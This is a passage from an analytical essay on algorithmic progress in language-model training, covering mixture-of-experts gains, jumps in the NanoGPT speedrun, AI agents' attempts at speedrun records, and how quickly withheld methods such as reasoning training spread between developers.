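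The models in the study were also very small. The largest Transformer had 29 million parameters, and Reflection AI found "little signal" in models with fewer than 500 million active parameters. But Reflection AI looks for differences of 5%, and a sevenfold difference is much easier to detect. The models' size therefore gives little reason to doubt the Transformer result at small scale, but more reason to doubt the numbers for components with small effects.

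The reconstruction leaves out better data, which Patel and Han (2026) tested separately in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. They trained models on combinations of public model recipes and public training datasets from 2019 to 2025. The oldest pair was GPT-2's recipe and OpenWebText, a small collection of pages linked from Reddit. The newest was OLMo-2's recipe and UltraFineWeb, a much larger and more carefully filtered collection. Prediction error is hard to compare between datasets, so they scored the models on ten easy benchmarks. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, better data gave a gain of 12 and better model recipes gave a gain of 3.7.

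These gains didn't multiply fully either. Patel and Han report a joint improvement of 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years, whereas multiplying the separate gains of 12-fold and 3.7-fold would give 44-fold. They conclude that data and model gains are mostly independent because adding the two effects explains 88% of the variation in scores, but effects can add up in test scores without the compute savings multiplying.

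Their experiment starts after the Transformer and gives every recipe its best split between parameters and tokens, so it excludes both of the large gains in the reconstruction. It is good evidence that data mattered more than the many later changes to the model, at least at small scale. It is unclear whether this holds for frontier models. Patel and Han suggest that careful filtering matters most for small models, which have little capacity to waste, and that a large model may do better with more text of lower average quality. They also argue that many model improvements were valuable mainly because they kept very large training runs from failing, a benefit that would not show up in small-scale measurements of efficiency.

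Post-training is another gap, because the reconstruction ends in 2023, before developers began training models to reason at length. This training reinforces a model's successes, so a model that almost never succeeds has little to learn from, and the method probably works poorly on models below a certain size. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, an essay from August 2026, gives this as a reason to expect gains that depend on scale, but identifies no experiment that measures how the gain changes with compute.

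### Mixture-of-experts

In an ordinary, "dense" Transformer, every token passes through all the parameters in each layer. A mixture-of-experts model replaces the largest part of the layer with many smaller networks, the experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. This lets the model store more without doing more arithmetic per token. Beam has 256 experts in most layers and uses 8 of them for each token, so it computes with only 23 billion of its 501 billion parameters for each token.

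Gundlach and colleagues did not test the mixture-of-experts design. They estimated a twofold gain from earlier studies and treated it as constant. Experiments devoted to the design have mostly found a larger gain that grows with compute.

In *Towards Greater Leverage*, Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained more than 300 models and fitted a formula for how much more compute-efficient a mixture-of-experts model is than a dense one. For a model that uses about 3% of its experts at a time, the formula predicts a more than sevenfold gain at 10²² FLOP, rising by roughly a quarter with each tenfold increase in compute. To test the formula, they trained a mixture-of-experts model with 0.85 billion active parameters and a dense model with 6.1 billion parameters on the same trillion tokens. The mixture-of-experts model did slightly better with less than a seventh of the compute. Most of the experiments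 behind the formula used 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP or less, so this tested the formula beyond the range it was fitted to, but only a short way beyond.

| Estimate | Gain over dense models | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2×, assumed constant | Earlier studies |
| Sanderson and colleagues | 7–11× | Comparisons of published models |
| Tian and colleagues | Over 7× at 10²² FLOP | Scaling experiments and one larger test |
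| Krajewski and colleagues | 20× at 10²⁰ FLOP, over 40× above 10²⁵ | Scaling experiments, extrapolated |

*Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts* (Krajewski, Ludziejewski and colleagues, 2024), which also varied the size of the experts, gives the highest estimate. Its largest model had 3.7 billion parameters, so the figure for 10²⁵ FLOP is a long extrapolation. *Joint MoE Scaling Laws* (Ludziejewski, Pióro and colleagues, 2025) also found, using more than 280 further runs, that the saving grows with scale.

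An earlier study by Aidan Clark and colleagues in 2022 had concluded the opposite, that the advantage shrinks as models grow and eventually disappears. Krajewski and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the amount of training data. Clark's group trained every model on 130 billion tokens, which was too little for the larger ones. When Krajewski's group gave larger models more data, the advantage grew with model size. Holding the amount of data fixed can therefore reverse the apparent effect of scale. The theory is also unsettled. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) discusses when adding experts mainly changes a scaling law's constants and not its exponents, in which case the gain would stay about the same at every scale.

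Replacing the assumed gain of 2 with 7 would raise the reconstructed total from 3,360 to about 11,800, much closer to the 22,000 that Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues' rate implies for the period. But this would slightly overstate the period's gains, because some of the best recipes for these models appeared only after 2023.

Sanderson and colleagues also tested scale dependence on two small models, with about 50 million and 110 million parameters. Sparse attention, in which each token looks at only some of the earlier ones, had a gain of 0.52 on the smaller model, meaning it nearly doubled the compute needed. On the larger model its gain was 0.96, close to neutral. The gain from multi-query attention, which saves memory by sharing keys and values, rose from 0.67 to 0.93. Sanderson and colleagues class both methods as compute-dependent advances, but neither helped even on the larger model. The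 combined gain from the supposedly compute-independent methods fell from 3.5 to 1.8 between the two sizes. With only two sizes and short training runs, these results are weak evidence for sorting methods into two kinds. They do show how a developer could reject a method after a small test when a larger one would have given a different answer.

### Rare inventions with gradual gains

If two changes supplied most of a decade's gain, large advances in training efficiency can happen, and a smooth trend line poorly describes how people discover them. The Transformer was probably a jump when it arrived. Extrapolation puts its efficiency gain over the LSTM at about 77-fold at 2017 compute, but the baseline is a basic LSTM of the kind available in 2012. Sanderson and colleagues compare it with the best rival translation systems of 2017 and get 20- to 50-fold, while *Algorithmic Progress in Language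 Models* gives a statistical estimate of 7.2-fold. At 2.7-fold a year, a gain between 7-fold and 77-fold equals two to four years of progress.

Between 2017 and 2023, the Transformer's efficiency advantage grew from about 77-fold to 352-fold, roughly 1.3-fold a year, because developers trained larger models. A company that had invented it in secret would have started with a smaller efficiency lead than the 2023 figure suggests, and would have had to keep buying compute to get the rest.

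Such gains favor developers with the most compute, even when everyone knows the method. With the exponents measured for the Transformer and the LSTM, a developer that trains with 100 times more compute than a rival gets a gain about 6 times larger than the rival's, so its lead in effective compute grows from 100-fold to about 600-fold. Mixture-of-experts models add a practical barrier, because all the experts have to fit in memory even though each token uses only a few. Ludziejewski and colleagues calculate that for a training budget of 10²⁴ FLOP, a dense model is best if it has to run on a single H100 chip, while a model with 16 experts is best on a machine with eight H100s.

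The same effect makes it harder to convert a jump in efficiency into years of progress. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of mixture-of-experts Transformers that use the same methods and ever more compute. The models' efficiency appears to grow by 63% a year compared with LSTMs, but not at all compared with dense Transformers if the gain from mixture-of-experts is constant. So someone judging a new private gain against current methods should arguably use a slower rate of progress, which makes the gain worth more years. Patel and Han measured a rate of 1.57-fold a year for data and model recipes together. At that rate, a tenfold gain would be worth about five years, compared with one year at Anson Ho's best guess of tenfold a year. Patel and Han's rate comes from small models, though, and may be too low for the frontier.

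Scale dependence also affects who could find the next large gain. A method that looks useless at 10¹⁸ FLOP might be excellent at 10²⁶, and only a few companies can afford to test it at that scale. But once developers reach the scale where a method works well, its advantage is hard to miss. Forethought argues that even a badly built Transformer would easily beat an LSTM at today's scale, so if nobody had invented the Transformer in 2017, somebody would probably have noticed its advantage by now. Rivals with similar compute would probably find a secret method of this kind themselves, while smaller developers might be unable to tell that it worked.

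Forethought describes each range of compute as having its own pool of possible improvements, which developers can explore only once they can run experiments at that scale. A developer training at 10³² FLOP might find methods that give no detectable benefit at 10²⁷. If so, the past decade is weak evidence about the size of future gains. The Transformer may be the largest gain of its kind, or larger ones may exist at scales nobody has tried.

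## What an open training contest shows about sudden gains

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed level of ability as fast as possible. Contestants publish their code and times, so the contest provides a dated list of individual efficiency gains. Such lists are rare. Statistical studies have to infer gains from finished models, and ablation studies reconstruct them years later. From January 2025 to August 2026, no single gain cut the training time by more than about 8%. Two records in September and October 2026 then together made training ten times faster.

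### The contest and its records

In *Modded-NanoGPT* (Jordan, 2024), contestants must use eight Nvidia H100 chips to train a network until its error on held-out text from FineWeb, a large collection of web pages, is 3.28 or less. A model with that error gives the correct next token an average probability of about 4% (a geometric mean), which is roughly as good as the smallest GPT-2. Contestants may change the network, the training method and the code that runs the chips, but not the stream of text. Because results vary by chance, they must also repeat the run enough times to show that its average error meets the target.

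The contest began with a 45-minute training run from May 2024. By January 2025 contestants had cut the time to three minutes, with five of their records each reducing it by 21% to 32%. Much of this improvement came from applying research that was already published. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, classified the 77 records up to March 2026 and found only one original invention among the first 20. A third of the later records were inventions, so the records since January 2025 are a better guide to how new discoveries arrive.

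Brunborg (2026), in *N-gram hinted language modeling*, lists the time before and after each of them.

| Cut in training time | Number of records | Combined speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1% | 31 | 1.2× |
| 1–1.9% | 23 | 1.3× |
| 2–3.9% | 15 | 1.5× |
| 4.8–8.1% | 5 | 1.4× |
| 40.9% (September 2026, 67.6 to 39.9 seconds) | 1 | 1.7× |
| 83.2% (October 2026, 39.9 to 6.7 seconds) | 1 | 6.0× |

Half of the 74 cuts before September were 1% or smaller. Together, the 74 cuts made training about 3.2 times faster in twenty months, a doubling every year. The September record brought the total speedup since January 2025 to 5.4 times. Brunborg's own October record made training another 6.0 times faster, a larger gain than the previous 75 records combined.

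Against a trend of doubling every year, the September gain equals about nine months of progress and the October gain about two and a half years. If the trend is measured from May 2024 instead, the fast early months raise it to about fivefold a year, and the October gain equals only 13 months of progress.

Anyone watching the contest had little reason to expect either record. In July 2026, METR (2026) used the speedrun to test AI agents partly because its progress had been "fairly regular". From interviews with two leading contestants and an AI model's reading of the code, METR estimated that each 1% improvement took about 16 hours of work, and that this had hardly changed as the time fell from three minutes to a minute and a half. It expected further improvements to get harder. At 16 hours for each 1%, the October gain would have taken about 2,800 hours, more than the 1,650 hours that METR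 roughly estimated all contestants had spent in the contest's first two years.

So a long run of small gains is weak evidence that the next gain will be small. But we can't estimate the probability of a large gain from this contest, because two in 76 is a tiny sample and the two are hardly independent. They came within two months of each other, and both rely on large tables of word sequences.

### Big tables and cheap lookups

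The September record combined at least six changes, several of which skip operations that contribute little. Normally a model scores all roughly 50,000 possible next tokens at every position in the text. "Sampled softmax" scores only some of them, and the record uses it early in training, when the model is still crude. The network also has fewer layers, and more of its arithmetic uses 8-bit numbers, which the chips process faster than longer ones.

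The same record adds a table with 84.6 million rows of adjustable numbers. A formula called a hash turns a short sequence of tokens into a row number, and the model adds the contents of that row to its calculations. The table can store far more than the network, but each token needs only a few rows, so the table adds very little arithmetic. Mixture-of-experts models save compute in a similar way.

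If six changes contributed equally, each cut the time by about 8%, roughly as much as the best ordinary records of the previous twenty months. So the September jump may have been several good improvements that arrived together rather than one discovery.

Brunborg's record is closer to a single idea. The contest machine has ordinary processors (CPUs) as well as H100s, and the CPUs had mostly sat idle. Brunborg used them to build a table from 37 billion tokens of text, listing which tokens follow each sequence of n tokens, or n-gram. The model receives the most common continuations as hints and learns how much weight to give them. A long n-gram, such as most of a line of Shakespeare, rarely has a match in the table, but when it does, the hint is usually right.

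The test text includes passages from *Moby-Dick*, *The Merchant of Venice* and the Book of Revelation that each occur one to five times in the 37 billion tokens. On such passages, a model without hints has an error of 3.4 to 4.6, which means it gives the correct token a probability of 1–3%. With hints, the error is 0.03 to 0.19, a probability of 83–97%. Most of the overall gain comes from more ordinary repetition, such as birthday wishes and advertisements.

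An earlier record in the contest used a similar idea, hashing pairs of tokens into a table, and cut the training time by 5.3%. METR traced the technique to work from 2017 and to Engram, a method from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Contestants could have learned from that record that tables of word sequences were useful, but not that a much larger table, used differently, would give a sixfold gain.

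Brunborg calls the result a world record, but there is no confirmation that the contest's maintainers have accepted it. The hints don't change the training stream, as the rules require, but they give the model information from far more text than it trains on, which some people may see as a way around the rule. A record-setting run in early 2025 trained on only 0.73 billion tokens. Jordan has kept a faster run off the official list before. In January 2025 a contestant beat the record by splitting the text into tokens differently, and Jordan judged the run interesting but outside the rules.

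### Seconds, operations and scale

The contest measures time, while a compute-equivalent gain counts operations. They are related by

speed-up = fall in operations × rise in operations per second

and only the fall in operations counts towards an efficiency jump. In the contest's first eight months, the difference was small. Time fell 15-fold and the number of training tokens fell nearly 14-fold, so most of the gain was probably a real saving in operations.

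Over longer periods, training time can fall by much more than the number of operations needed. METR cites an estimate by Whitfill that training GPT-2 on fixed hardware became 707 times faster between 2019 and 2026. Whitfill and Gundlach both estimate that the operations needed fell only 1.6- or 1.7-fold a year, which compounds to between 27-fold and 41-fold over seven years. Much of the remaining speedup came from getting the chips to do the same work faster.

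The September record combines both kinds of saving. Having fewer layers reduces the number of operations, but using 8-bit numbers only makes each operation quicker, as does storing the chips' instructions once and replaying them. The October record is even harder to convert. Looking things up in a table takes hardly any floating-point arithmetic, so a count of training FLOP would leave out most of the work the CPUs do. The finished model also needs its table every time someone uses it, so running it takes more resources, which offsets some of the saving in training.

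The contest's models are also tiny. By the usual rule of thumb, an early-2025 record took about 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, nearly 200 million times less than a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP. Jordan agrees that some of the contest's methods are unlikely to work on large models, but he scaled up the October 2024 version to 1.5 billion parameters, about 12 times the usual size. The larger model matched the largest GPT-2 on a test of common sense and cost $233 to train, about 2.5 times less than the baseline's $576. On the small model, the contest's methods had by then made training 3.4 to 3.75 times faster, so much of the gain, but not all of it, carried over to the larger model.

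One invention from the contest has done much better than that. An optimizer is the method that turns a model's errors into adjustments to its parameters. Muon, which entered the contest in October 2024, takes the matrix of adjustments for each part of the network and factors it as

adjustment = U × S × Vᵀ

where S holds the strength of the adjustment in each direction. Muon then drops S, so that directions with a weak signal get as large an adjustment as those with a strong one. Jordan found that the model needed about a third fewer training examples as a result, for less than 2% extra time. The Chinese models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, which are about as large as frontier models get in public, later used it.

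Muon cut the record by 21% when it was introduced. Six weeks later, a contestant cut it by 30%, mainly by switching to a newly released software library. The size of a gain in the contest is evidently a poor guide to its value at scale, which is a reason for caution about the sixfold gain in particular. A network that trains for seven seconds has little time to learn even common phrases, so a table containing them helps it a lot. A commercial model is trained on trillions of tokens and learns most of those phrases anyway. Hints might still help it with facts that appear only a few times in its training text, which Brunborg notes language models learn badly, but the speedrun cannot test this.

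### Can AI agents find large gains?

AI agents could make jumps more common if they can search for them cheaply and continuously. Their official contributions to the speedrun have been small so far. They share credit with humans for four of the records up to March 2026, each of which cut the time by 0.5% to 1.3%. But one of the agents noticed that the code had been ignoring a setting for months, which the human contestants had missed.

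METR also gave six models up to $10,000 each for computing and let them try to improve the March 2026 record for up to five days. Claude Opus 4.8 made training about 1.5% faster and GPT-5.5 about 1% faster, while two older models found no improvements that held up when rechecked. The contest's maintainer would have accepted roughly 70% of the better models' ideas, but described the changes as "mostly fiddling with knobs".

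Longer runs with newer models produced better results. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* covers 153 autonomous runs by 18 models on a separate track of the contest. This track scores optimizers by the number of training steps they need. The baseline is 3,290 steps and the human record is 2,600.

| Model | Best result, in steps | Share of the gap to the human record | Days of work |
|---|---|---|---|
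| Claude Fable 5 | 2,726 | 82% | 8.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2,920 | 54% | 2.9 |
| Kimi K3 | 2,930 | 52% | 3.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,042 | 36% | 6.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 8% | 1.1 |

Fable 5 ran 811 experiments and made half of its progress after the first day, so more time helped. But none of these runs came near a twofold gain. No agent beat the human record, which is only 21% below the baseline. A twofold gain may not be possible on this track, because contestants can't add a lookup table or use idle processors.

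The agents are improving quickly. In 2025, *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* found that agents struggled to reproduce known records even with detailed hints. By May 2026, Prime Intellect reported that agents were very good at tuning settings and combining methods, though they had few new ideas and needed fresh human records to keep improving. Claude Opus kept stopping work, while OpenAI's Codex could spend hours on the same few settings. Agents that are good at tuning and combining seem more likely to produce a record like September's, which combined many changes, than one like October's, which began when someone noticed that the CPUs were idle.

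## How long developers have kept methods to themselves

Contestants in the speedrun must publish their code, so anyone can build on a new record immediately. A company that finds a cheaper way to train models doesn't have to share it. The best-documented case of a withheld method is OpenAI's training of models to reason at length. A rival matched many of the results in about four months. Other methods may have stayed private for much longer without outsiders knowing.

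### Four major changes

Since 2017, developers have published three of the following methods and withheld one.

| Method | First known use | Published? | Later public use by a rival | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Google, June 2017 | Yes | OpenAI's first GPT, June 2018 | 12 months |
| Mixture-of-experts in a very large Transformer | Google's GShard, June 2020 | Yes | Beijing Academy of AI's Wu Dao 2.0, June 2021; Mistral's Mixtral, December 2023 | 11 months; 3.5 years |
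| Chinchilla scaling | DeepMind, March 2022 | Yes | Meta's LLaMA, February 2023 | 11 months |
| Reasoning training | OpenAI's o1-preview, September 2024 | Results only | DeepSeek's R1-Lite-Preview, November 2024; DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | 69 days; 130 days |

The withheld method spread fastest. Rivals took about a year to put each published method into a notable model, so secrecy can't explain those delays. Rivals had to decide that the method was worth a large training run, then build the software and pay for the run. Mixture-of-experts models also need a lot of memory, which probably helps explain the long wait for Mixtral. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, credit Mixtral with moving open models, whose parameters anyone can download, towards the level of GPT-4.

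The table may also overstate some delays, because it includes only uses that developers disclosed. According to ChinaTalk's *What it takes to compete in AI*, GPT-4 finished training in August 2022. That was less than five months after DeepMind published the Chinchilla result. OpenAI did not disclose in its GPT-4 report whether the model used the Chinchilla rule or a mixture of experts.

### From o1 to DeepSeek-R1

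On 12 September 2024, OpenAI announced o1, a model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports that o1 solved 74% of the problems on AIME, a difficult mathematics exam for American high school students, compared with 12% for the earlier GPT-4o. OpenAI disclosed that it had used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training makes the successful ones more likely. It also showed that o1 improved with more training and with more time to think. But it did not describe the algorithm, the training problems or the amount of compute.

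OpenAI hid o1's raw reasoning from users and showed them a summary, citing "competitive advantage" among its reasons. In *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, Willison took that phrase to mean that OpenAI didn't want rivals to train models on the reasoning.

Sixty-nine days later, DeepSeek (2024) launched R1-Lite-Preview and reported that it matched o1-preview, the early, publicly available version of o1, on AIME and another mathematics test. One user who tried it agreed about competition mathematics in the forum thread *DeepSeek beats o1-preview on math, ties on coding; will release weights*, but found it worse than even the original GPT-4 at understanding a short story.

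DeepSeek released the finished model, R1, on 20 January 2025 and explained the training in *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025). The core of the method is fairly simple:

1. Start with a strong pre-trained model. DeepSeek used DeepSeek-V3-Base, a mixture-of-experts model trained on 14.8 trillion tokens.
2. Give it a mathematics or programming problem with a checkable answer, and have it write 16 solutions.
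3. Reward each solution by fixed rules, mainly for getting the right answer.
4. Compare each reward with the average for the 16 solutions:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

5. Adjust the model's parameters to make solutions with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely.

Suppose 4 of the 16 solutions are correct and get a reward of 1, while the others get 0. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct solution has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. If all 16 are wrong, they get the same reward and the model learns nothing from them, so the model has to be fairly strong at the start.

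DeepSeek first applied this method to a model called R1-Zero, without first showing it worked examples of reasoning. Over 10,400 training steps, its AIME score rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and its answers grew much longer. R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed Chinese with English. To address this, DeepSeek added thousands of conversational examples and further rounds of training for R1.

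R1 scored 79.8% on AIME, compared with 74.4% for o1, and also did better at competitive programming. On GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, it scored 71.5% to o1's 77.3%. Each company ran its own tests, so small differences mean little. Cloutier and colleagues ran a broader set of tests and found that R1 still trailed o1-preview by 12.1 points. On their measure, DeepSeek caught up only with an updated R1 in May 2025. Its lag behind o1-preview was therefore 69 days, 130 days or eight and a half months, depending on the test.

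Before DeepSeek began the reasoning training, V3 may also have picked up some of its ability from answers written by OpenAI's models. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the web pages used to train V3 contained many such answers, though they say they did not add them deliberately.

### Did DeepSeek have an efficiency jump?

R1's release caused the chipmaker Nvidia's share price to fall sharply, and many people concluded that DeepSeek had made AI training dramatically cheaper. But Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025) that V3's cost was about what the existing trend predicted. He did consider V3 more innovative than R1, because it managed the memory used by attention better and pushed the mixture-of-experts design further than before.

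Amodei compared V3 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older Anthropic model. DeepSeek put the cost of V3's training run at about $6 million, while Sonnet cost "a few $10M's". Amodei guessed that the cost of training a model to a given level falls about fourfold a year, so a newer model should be three or four times cheaper. He also judged V3 to be worse than Sonnet, by a margin equivalent to another factor of two in cost. Together, these estimates imply that V3 would be on trend if it cost about eight times less than Sonnet. If "a few" means two to five, V3 cost between three and eight times less, so it was "on-trend at best".

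Comparing training compute gives a similar result. Epoch AI's estimates, which are speculative for Sonnet, also imply that Sonnet used about eight times as much compute as V3. But Amodei's fourfold trend is a guess, and it describes cost, which falls partly because chips improve. His factor of two is also a rough judgment. If V3 was actually as good as Sonnet, an eightfold saving would put V3 about six months ahead of a fourfold yearly trend.

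Amodei was not a neutral observer, since he ran a competitor and was arguing that the United States should keep restricting chip exports to China. That case would look weaker if DeepSeek had overcome the restrictions with better methods. But he knew what Sonnet had cost. The numbers support his conclusion that V3 was not a jump of several years, although they are also consistent with a lead of several months.

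Amodei considered R1 less impressive because reasoning training was still new. Companies were spending so little on it that raising spending from $0.1 million to $1 million could bring huge gains, and any company with a strong pre-trained model could join in. He expected this to stop once the leaders spent hundreds of millions of dollars on it. If he was right, R1 shows how quickly a rival can copy a method while it is cheap, and the same method could take longer to copy once good results require a very large training run.

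### The retreat from publication

OpenAI's March 2023 technical report on GPT-4 gave test scores but left out the model's size, design, training data, training method and compute. OpenAI cited competition and safety as its reasons. ChinaTalk later described work at the leading companies as "closed-door research".

Google DeepMind also became more guarded. According to Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025), the *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. Researchers often also had to convince several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing. The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025) says the newspaper based its account on seven current and former DeepMind scientists. One researcher told the newspaper, "I cannot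 imagine us putting out the transformer papers for general use now." OpenAI had built its GPT models on the Transformer, and Mora's *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models* describes the new policy as an attempt to stop rivals from benefiting that way again.

Companies also fell behind on publishing documents about finished models. Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro missing model card* (2025) found that Google had released a leading model without its usual safety documentation. OpenAI had published the equivalent document for its Deep Research tool weeks late, and critics complained that Meta's report on Llama 4 was too short. Such documents mostly cover risks and test results, so even one published on time may reveal little about training methods.

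By 2026, outsiders often lacked even a rough figure for a new model's training compute. Epoch AI's data from May 2026 has no estimate for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 or Gemini 3.1 Pro. It has one for Kimi K2.5, an open Chinese model, but not for its successor, K2.6. So some of the gaps may only mean that Epoch had not yet made an estimate. Without a compute figure, outsiders can't measure a new model's training efficiency.

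Some developers still publish a great deal. DeepSeek explained R1's training in detail, and Reflection AI described how it chooses changes to its training recipe. But openness can be temporary. Anson Ho's essay *Keeping up with the GPTs* (Epoch AI, 2026) notes that Alibaba keeps its best models closed and that Meta, once the main American advocate of open models, has been moving away from them.

### How methods reach other developers

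Researchers take what they know with them when they change jobs. Arthur Mensch, who co-wrote the Chinchilla paper at DeepMind, founded Mistral in 2023 with two researchers who had worked on Meta's LLaMA, and Mistral released Mixtral by the end of that year. Amodei and his co-founders had studied scaling laws at OpenAI before they started Anthropic. A researcher who leaves also knows which experiments failed, which can save a new employer months of work even if the researcher shares no documents.

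Staff moves can also help the leading developers, which can offer higher pay to people who have found useful methods elsewhere. Ho estimates that junior researchers earn about $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek.

Papers and open models spread methods more widely. AI Proem's *The Gala, the Suburbs, and the "Months Behind" Myth in LLM Labs* reports an explanation in which DeepSeek supplies a strong base model and other Chinese developers close much of the remaining gap through post-training. American companies can also read DeepSeek's papers, and Amodei expected them to adopt any of its improvements they had not already found.

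Competitors can learn from a product that something is possible, even when its maker explains little. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, won a major competition in late 2020. A small academic team that knew only its general design built a similar system, RoseTTAFold, within seven months and published it the same day DeepMind published the full method. RoseTTAFold was less accurate, scoring about 80% to AlphaFold 2's 90%, but Ho estimates that it took half the training compute. Knowing the general design saved the team much of the search, though the team did not recover everything that made AlphaFold 2 work.

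OpenAI's announcement of o1 gave rivals similar help, and they were already researching related methods. Cloutier and colleagues mention OpenAI's earlier paper on rewarding individual steps of reasoning and its hiring of Noam Brown, a researcher known for game-playing AI, as clues to its plans. By mid-2024, they write, every major developer was publishing research on letting models compute for longer when answering.

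Rivals can also copy a model's abilities through distillation, which means training their own models on its answers. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with Claude. MiniMax allegedly collected at least 10 million exchanges, which Ho estimates could amount to 100 billion tokens. DeepSeek used about 4 billion tokens of examples to pass on much of R1's reasoning ability to smaller models.

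Ho tentatively estimates that distillation can make training several times more efficient, and far more efficient on some narrow tests. But it works less well for smaller models. A 32-billion-parameter model trained on R1's answers scored 72.6% on AIME, close to R1's own score, while a 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 28.9%. Distillation also passes on what a model can do without revealing how its developer trained it. If a rival used a secret method to train a model with half the usual compute, other developers could not learn the method by training on that model's answers.

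Of the ways methods spread between companies, theft is the hardest to document, because a company may never notice it. In January 2026 a US jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and stealing trade secrets about the chips and software Google's AI data centers use to train models. In August 2025 xAI sued a former engineer, and the next month it sued OpenAI, alleging that departing staff had taken trade secrets there. OpenAI rejected the allegations. None of these cases has established that a developer caught up by using a stolen training method.

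### How far behind other developers are

Because so few methods have a clear history, researchers usually measure the lag between finished models.

| Comparison | Period | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Open models behind closed ones, many tests (Epoch AI) | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months on average |
| The same comparison (Epoch AI) | January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Chinese models behind American ones (Epoch AI) | Since 2023 | 7 months on average, range 4 to 14 |
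| Open models behind closed ones, cyber skills (Epoch AI) | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

Epoch AI's four-month figure is an average over all the days in the period. For each day, Epoch takes the best open model available and finds the latest date when the best model of any kind was not significantly better. The lag is the time since that date. This test is generous, because an open model counts as having caught up even if it beats the older model in only 5% of simulated re-estimates of their scores. If the open model's estimated score has to be higher, the average lag is six months.

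Epoch AI's seven-month figure for Chinese models may seem odd, since most leading open models now come from China. Part of the explanation is that the best open models in 2023 and early 2024 were American, including Meta's Llama series. *How far behind are open models*, a 2026 analysis of 17 benchmarks, finds that Chinese open models lagged notably further behind than open models in general until July 2024, and that the two lags are nearly the same after that.

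The same analysis finds a lag of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can train towards public tests, even by accident, so the private tests are probably a better guide. The private tests may have a smaller bias in the other direction, because the people who run them often use outside companies to host Chinese models, and a faulty installation can lower a model's score.

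Estimates of how far open models lag behind closed ones can change quickly, as they have for cyber skills. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI)'s *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag at four to seven months in July 2026, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. The Chinese model GLM-5.2 matched a closed model released four months earlier on short tasks, but on simulated attacks against whole networks it matched one released nearly seven months earlier. AISI warned that open models might take longer to match the large advances two closed models made in April. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported a lag of six to seven months for the newer GLM-5.3.

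Researchers disagree about whether followers are getting faster. Cloutier and colleagues measure how long open models took to match the first leading closed model of each of three recent eras. The first took about 17 months, if one counts from the release of GPT-3.5 Turbo in March 2023, the second took 8.5 months, and the third took 4.8. *How far behind are open models* finds that the lag was shortest around the release of R1 and has grown since. The studies use different tests, and matching the first model of an era is easier than matching the best model available today. Cloutier and colleagues prefer Claude Fable 5 for daily work, although the open Kimi K3 may score higher on their tests.

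### Why a lag in ability differs from a lag in method

A model's release date doesn't reveal when its developer first got the method to work. Suppose the leader holds a working method for some time before releasing a model that uses it, and a rival does the same. Then

lag in method = lag between releases + leader's holding time − rival's holding time

GPT-4 finished training 218 days before its release, according to Cloutier and colleagues. Suppose OpenAI also held reasoning training for 218 days, and DeepSeek had it working 30 days before releasing R1. With 130 days between the two companies' releases, OpenAI would have had the method 130 + 218 − 30 = 318 days before DeepSeek. Both holding times are only illustrative, but they show that a developer could be more than ten months ahead in private when the releases are about four months apart.

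The lag between releases can also be much longer than the time a rival needs to copy a method. Ho heard a rumor that Anthropic had reproduced reasoning training within about two weeks of the o1 announcement. Anthropic released its first reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 165 days after the announcement. If the rumor is true, Anthropic spent most of that time turning a method it already had into a product. OpenAI's head start would be those two weeks plus however long it had used the method before the announcement.

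A developer can stay ahead because it has more compute, even if it has no secret methods. GPT-4 stayed at the top of Epoch's index of ability for a record length of time, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). That doesn't prove OpenAI had a method nobody else could find, because Epoch estimates that GPT-4 used about 26 times more training compute than Llama 2-70B, the leading open model of mid-2023. Meta could have known every method in GPT-4 and still been unable to match it with the compute used for Llama 2-70B. Training also takes time, perhaps three months for a large model, so a rival that learned a new model's methods on the day of its release would still be behind for a while.

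A developer with plenty of compute can fall behind as well. Google's Gemini 3 led the field in late 2025, but by August 2026 Google's models trailed the best American ones, according to Fortune's *How stalled models, missed deadlines and staff burnout lead to the unraveling* (2026). The company had missed two target dates for the next version. Outsiders can't tell how much of that lag, if any, came from a method that Google lacked.

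Distillation can let a rival catch up in ability without learning the method behind it. The rival might release a comparable model after four months but still need twice the compute to make one from scratch. For a private gain in training efficiency, this hidden difference in compute matters more than the published lags.

### Secrets that nobody has found

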